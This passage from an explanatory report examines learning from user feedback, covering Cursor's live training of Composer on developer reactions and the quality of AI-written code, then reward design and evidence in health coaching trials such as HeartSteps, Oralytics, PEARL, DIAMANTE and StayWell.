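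The argument is weakest for defects that users don't notice in time to affect the feedback, which Composer usually receives within an hour of suggesting an edit. In one case from *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant. The faulty code stayed in an Intel project for more than three weeks. A reward based on whether the code was still there after a day would have counted the edit as a success.

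The same study ran automated checks on 302,600 sets of code changes whose records named an AI tool. It found that 22.7% of the issues these changes introduced were still in the latest version of the code. Most of the detected issues were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it, so users have little reason to complain about them at first.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%. Both increases persisted, and the analysis suggests they slowed later work.

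Most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when users chose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The results therefore can't show that Composer's live training caused defects, but they do show that developers may keep code whose problems appear later. A reward based on early reactions would not account for those problems.

A study summarised by Cursor is more favourable. After the company made its agent the default, organisations already using Cursor merged 39% more sets of code changes, relative to the trend in organisations that didn't use it. The share they later reversed didn't change significantly, and the rate of bug fixes fell slightly, though these measures miss defects that no one has found. These organisations may review code more carefully than the open-source projects, half of which had three contributors or fewer.

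### Longer tasks and later models

Live training becomes harder as tasks get longer. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between reactions. Feedback would then be rarer, but clearer because users would judge a finished result. If a task took six hours and Cursor released a new version every five, the reaction would arrive after the next release and would no longer be on-policy. In simulated training, Cursor reduces this problem by loading new weights partway through an attempt.

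A reaction to a long task also gives little information about which step went wrong, and one failed tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore corrected individual steps. It inserted a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the faulty step, then trained the model to match those probabilities when the hint was absent. This resembles the self-distillation method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, except that Cursor used a hint in place of the user's reply.

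Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would leave each version with far fewer reactions to learn from. Few companies could supply the 140,000 responses per version needed to detect a change like the one in the A/B test, especially within five hours.

In Robinson's account of Cursor's training, users' reactions have a less direct role. Cursor uses ratings, comments and A/B tests to find weaknesses, then designs tests, training tasks and rewards to address them. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the model, which Cursor trained with SpaceXAI, learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. *Introducing Grok 4.6* and *Introducing Grok 4.7* describe reinforcement learning on demanding tasks but don't mention live training on users' reactions. Cursor may still use live training for Composer or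 Tab. The less direct approach is slower, but it gives engineers a chance to work out why users reacted as they did before those reactions change the model.

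## Health coaching trials: learning from outcomes as well as ratings

Cursor's measure of whether code stays in a project tracks benefit to the user more closely than a thumbs up does. Some health apps can track benefit more closely still, because a sensor records the behaviour they are meant to change, such as walking or toothbrushing. These apps send short prompts to a person's phone and learn when a prompt helps. Often the app only has to decide whether to send a prompt, but the results are noisy and people tire of being prompted.

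### Assigning each prompt by chance

An ordinary trial assigns each person once, to the app or to a comparison group. In a micro-randomised trial, the app randomly sends or withholds a prompt at each opportunity. Researchers then compare what people do after a prompt with what they do when none is sent.

HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, began with such a trial. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) used that trial to design a version that learns. Five times a day for 42 days, each of 37 inactive adults could get a walking suggestion with a probability of 0.30, which allowed up to 7,770 random draws.

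The design measures the short-term effect of a prompt and shows when it is largest. In HeartSteps, the effect faded as people spent longer in the study. The design doesn't show whether the app improves anyone's health, because every participant uses it. It also can't show whether a learned policy beats a fixed one unless researchers assign some people to each.

### HeartSteps: the future cost of a suggestion

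The learning version of HeartSteps was rewarded for the logarithm of the number of steps a person took in the 30 minutes after each decision. A suggestion might get someone walking now but make them ignore later ones, and a reward covering only the next half hour would not capture that later effect. The algorithm therefore tracks a "dosage". At each decision point, it multiplies the dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the previous decision point. A suggestion's contribution halves in a little under three days.

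From the dosage, the algorithm estimates η(x), the future reward that one more suggestion would cost. It then sends a suggestion with probability

P(immediate gain > η(x)),

kept between 0.1 and 0.8. Suppose the estimated gain has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10. With no future cost the probability would be 84%, which the limit reduces to 80%. A cost of 0.10 gives 50%, and a cost of 0.25 gives 7%, which the limit raises to 10%. The limits keep the learner exploring, but they also mean that it sometimes sends suggestions it expects to do more harm than good.

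HeartSteps learns about each person separately and updates every night, starting from a prior based on the earlier trial. Its regression codes the action as 1 for a suggestion and 0 for none, then subtracts the probability of sending a suggestion. This keeps the estimated effect of a suggestion accurate even if the model is wrong about how much the person would have walked without one.

HeartSteps has not shown that learning beats a fixed policy. Liao and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations and on early data from eight people, whose steps they compared before and after suggestions. The protocol for HeartSteps II, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, describes a year-long trial with a single group. Comparing versions of HeartSteps wouldn't show this either, because the participants, technology and content changed across the app's four deployments,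 according to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026).

### Oralytics: brushing quality and too many messages

Oralytics prompts people at risk of dental disease, whose electric toothbrushes record how they brush. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the reward as

R = min(B − P, 180) − C,

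where B is the number of seconds spent brushing, P is the number spent pressing too hard and C is a cost for sending too many messages. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 10 has a brushing quality of 120. The limit of 180 removes any reward for making people brush too long.

The cost is zero when the app stays silent. When it sends a message,

C = ξ₁ · [recent quality > 111 and recent message rate > 0.5] + ξ₂ · [recent message rate > 0.8],

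where each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. "Recent" means a weighted average over the past week. If two people have each received messages 60% of the time, another message costs ξ₁ for the good brusher and nothing for the poor one.

The penalty for sending messages is necessary because the researchers assumed that a message never makes the next brushing session worse. If the reward counted only that session, withholding a message would never increase it. The researchers tuned ξ₁ and ξ₂ in simulations based on brushing data from people who had received no messages, so they assumed the harm from too many messages rather than measuring it.

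The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 people, each taking part for 70 days with two decisions a day. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm, a form of Thompson sampling with one model for all participants, updated every Sunday. The model used the time of day, recent brushing, recent messages and whether the person had opened the app the day before. It learned which situations call for a prompt rather than what each person responds to. In simulations based on the trial, pooling everyone's data gave an average brushing quality of 69.7 seconds, against 69.4 with a separate learner for each person. The gain is tiny, but it suggests that 140 decisions per person were too few for separate learning to improve results.

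Changing the algorithm by hand during the trial would have made the results hard to replicate, so the team planned for failures in advance. Every morning the system produced a schedule covering 70 days, so a phone that missed an update could keep using its last schedule. If the system couldn't build a schedule, it sent prompts with a probability of 0.5. It left missing or malformed data out of the weekly update. The trial needed all three safeguards. The service failed twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 people the first time and 24 the second, and their phones kept using the old schedules. An engineering error still made the data from seven participants unusable.

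To find out whether the algorithm had learned anything, the team used a resampling method from *Did we personalize?* (2023). For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times as if prompts had no effect there, then compared the results with what the algorithm had learned in the real trial. It had learned that evening prompts helped poor brushers who had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app, and this result was unlikely to be due to chance. It had also learned that morning prompts didn't help people who were brushing fairly well, had received more prompts and had opened the app. A third apparent pattern, for poor brushers in the morning, was no stronger than chance would produce.

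This is evidence that the algorithm learned something, but not that people brushed better than they would have with a fixed schedule. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) confirms that the trial had only one group. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists a follow-up trial with 230 people, but it compares coaching with no coaching, so it won't isolate the value of learning either.

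Many prompts also came too late to work. The first trial scheduled them using the brushing times people gave when they enrolled. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that people had brushed before the prompt in 47.6% of the half-days with both a prompt and brushing. If half of all prompts can't work, the average effect is half as large, and a learner needs about four times as much data to detect it.

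The follow-up trial therefore learns when each person brushes, though it still sends each prompt with a fixed probability of 0.5. Among the first 20 people to finish, the learned time fell within the three hours before brushing in 58.8% of cases, compared with 48.8% for the times people had given. The prompts are better timed, but Gullapalli and colleagues don't yet report whether people brush better.

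### Trials that compared learned prompts with others

The most direct test is Google's *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to learned prompts, fixed prompts, random prompts or no prompts. The fixed policy chose prompts using each person's survey answers about obstacles to exercise. The learned policy was a contextual bandit that chose one of six themes and one of two times each day. Its reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours, relative to the person's usual level. The table shows how many more daily steps people gained with learned prompts than with each alternative.

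| Compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | +238 (p = 0.002) | +135 (adjusted p = 0.195) |
| Random prompts | +218 (p = 0.005) | +147 (adjusted p = 0.195) |
| No prompts | +296 (p < 0.001) | +210 (p = 0.012) |

The learning policy outperformed the fixed policy in the first month by about 4% of people's usual steps. But the main planned comparison was in the second month, when the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −25 to +295 steps, so a lasting advantage is plausible but unproven. The analysis also left out more than 40% of those assigned, partly because it required step data from both months. If the prompts affected who kept wearing the tracker, the groups may no longer have been comparable.

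The fixed policy did no better than random prompts. It often sent prompts about using one's surroundings, the theme users rated worst. Some of these prompts wrongly assumed that people had pavements or stairs nearby. A thumbs down was informative here, although ratings had little influence on the learned policy. The exit survey was less trustworthy, since 10.8% of respondents in the no-prompt group gave a favourable rating to the customisation of prompts they had never received.

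A smaller trial, DIAMANTE, found a larger effect. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, followed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression for 24 weeks. Daily steps rose by 19% when a learned policy chose the messages and by 1.6% when they were chosen at random. But the learned policy also sent more messages. It left out the motivational message 9.3% of the time, compared with 24.3% for the random policy. The trial didn't test a fixed rule of sending a message every day, which might have done just as well.

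StayWell, a text-message programme for mental health, learned from ratings instead. People rated their mood from 1 to 9 each day, and the algorithm chose messages to raise that rating. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 1,121 people that also measured depression with a standard questionnaire at the start and after 60 days. Depression scores fell by 27% with messages chosen by the algorithm, 23% with random messages and 24% with mood questions alone, and the differences weren't significant.

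The algorithm may have had too little data to learn well, so this result doesn't prove that mood was the wrong target. It learned about each person separately, from about 44 ratings, and chose among seven message options and three times of day. An exploratory analysis found that people with milder depression improved more with learned messages than with random ones. StayWell still shows the value of a separate outcome measure, because mood ratings alone couldn't have shown whether depression improved.

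### Estimating an untried policy from logs

A coach built on a language model has many more options than a prompting app, and testing each one on people would take a long time. Offline policy evaluation uses the logs of one policy to estimate how well another would have done. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied it to a coach that could search the web, analyse a user's health data with code and send emails. Seven students used the coach over 23 sessions and rated 280 of its responses from 1 to 5 stars.

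The basic method weights each logged reward r by w = π_new(a | x)/π_log(a | x), the same weight that corrects for data from an older policy, and estimates the new policy's reward as Σwr / Σw.

Suppose a coach used a tool for 80 of 100 calculation requests, with an average reward of 0.8, and for 20 of 100 requests for encouragement, with an average reward of −0.2. The plain average over the responses that used tools is 0.60, which is too high an estimate for a policy that always uses tools, because that policy would also use them for the other 80 requests for encouragement. The correct estimate weights each response by the inverse of how often the coach used a tool for that type of request. The weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for calculations and 1/0.2 = 5 for encouragement, which give an average of 0.30.

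Because users hadn't rated every response, Ozolcer and Bae estimated satisfaction with a second formula,

V = (1/T) Σ [q(x, π_new) + (m/p) · w · (r − q(x, a))].

Here T is the number of responses, q is a model's prediction of the rating, m is 1 if the user gave a rating and 0 otherwise, and p is the estimated chance that the user gives one. The formula starts from the ratings predicted for the new policy, then corrects them using the model's errors on the responses that users rated.

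Both methods depend on how likely the coach was to take each action. The coach hadn't recorded these probabilities, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them afterwards, and their estimates for tool use were off by about 16 percentage points on average. If the true probability was 20% and the estimate was 36%, a weight that should be 5 would be only 2.8.

The next table compares always using a tool with never using one. Health literacy here means the ability to find and use health information online, and self-efficacy means confidence in one's ability to handle problems. The objective score is mainly +1 for a tool that worked, −1 for one that failed and 0 if no tool was used, with small adjustments for qualities such as speed and clarity. Satisfaction is measured in standard deviations.

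| Health literacy | Self-efficacy | Change in objective score | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

Always using tools raised the estimated objective score in three groups but raised satisfaction in only one. For users with low health literacy and high self-efficacy, it lowered both. A developer who looked only at the average could easily miss this, because always using tools ranked first of four policies on a score that combined satisfaction with the objective measures (0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using them).

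The evidence for these group differences is very weak. With seven people in four groups, at least one group had no more than one member, so a row in the table may describe a single student. Ozolcer and Bae give no confidence intervals for the group differences. The 95% intervals for the combined score overlap, at 0.001 to 0.524 for always using tools and −0.045 to 0.198 for never using them. These intervals are probably too narrow to describe new users, because the researchers calculated them by resampling sessions instead of people. The study is a good reason to check results for each group separately, but it doesn't establish that tools are bad for any kind of user.

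### Where outcomes fall short

An objective score doesn't necessarily measure benefit. The health coach earned +1 for a labelled chart whether or not the chart helped anyone. HeartSteps would earn reward for getting someone to walk at noon instead of in the evening, even if they walked no further that day. The 24-hour window in PEARL reduces this problem, but steps are still only a proxy for health. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* also lists use of the app as a possible reward for HeartSteps, which would bring back the problem of rewarding engagement.

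The outcomes that matter most also arrive too late to guide daily decisions. Tooth decay can take years to develop, but Oralytics followed each participant for 70 days. A practical compromise is to learn from a fast measure and check the result against a slower one, as StayWell did. Longer trials will also help. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a planned trial that will follow 150 cardiac patients for about 36 weeks, half of whom will receive learned personalisation. But it may be too small to detect a modest advantage, since PEARL's second-month result was inconclusive even with 7,711 people.

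Most conversations with an assistant have no agreed outcome to measure. Dentists recommend two minutes of brushing, but personal advice has no comparable standard. A developer could ask the user months later whether the advice had helped, but the answer would be another rating, and the user would not know how a different choice would have turned out.
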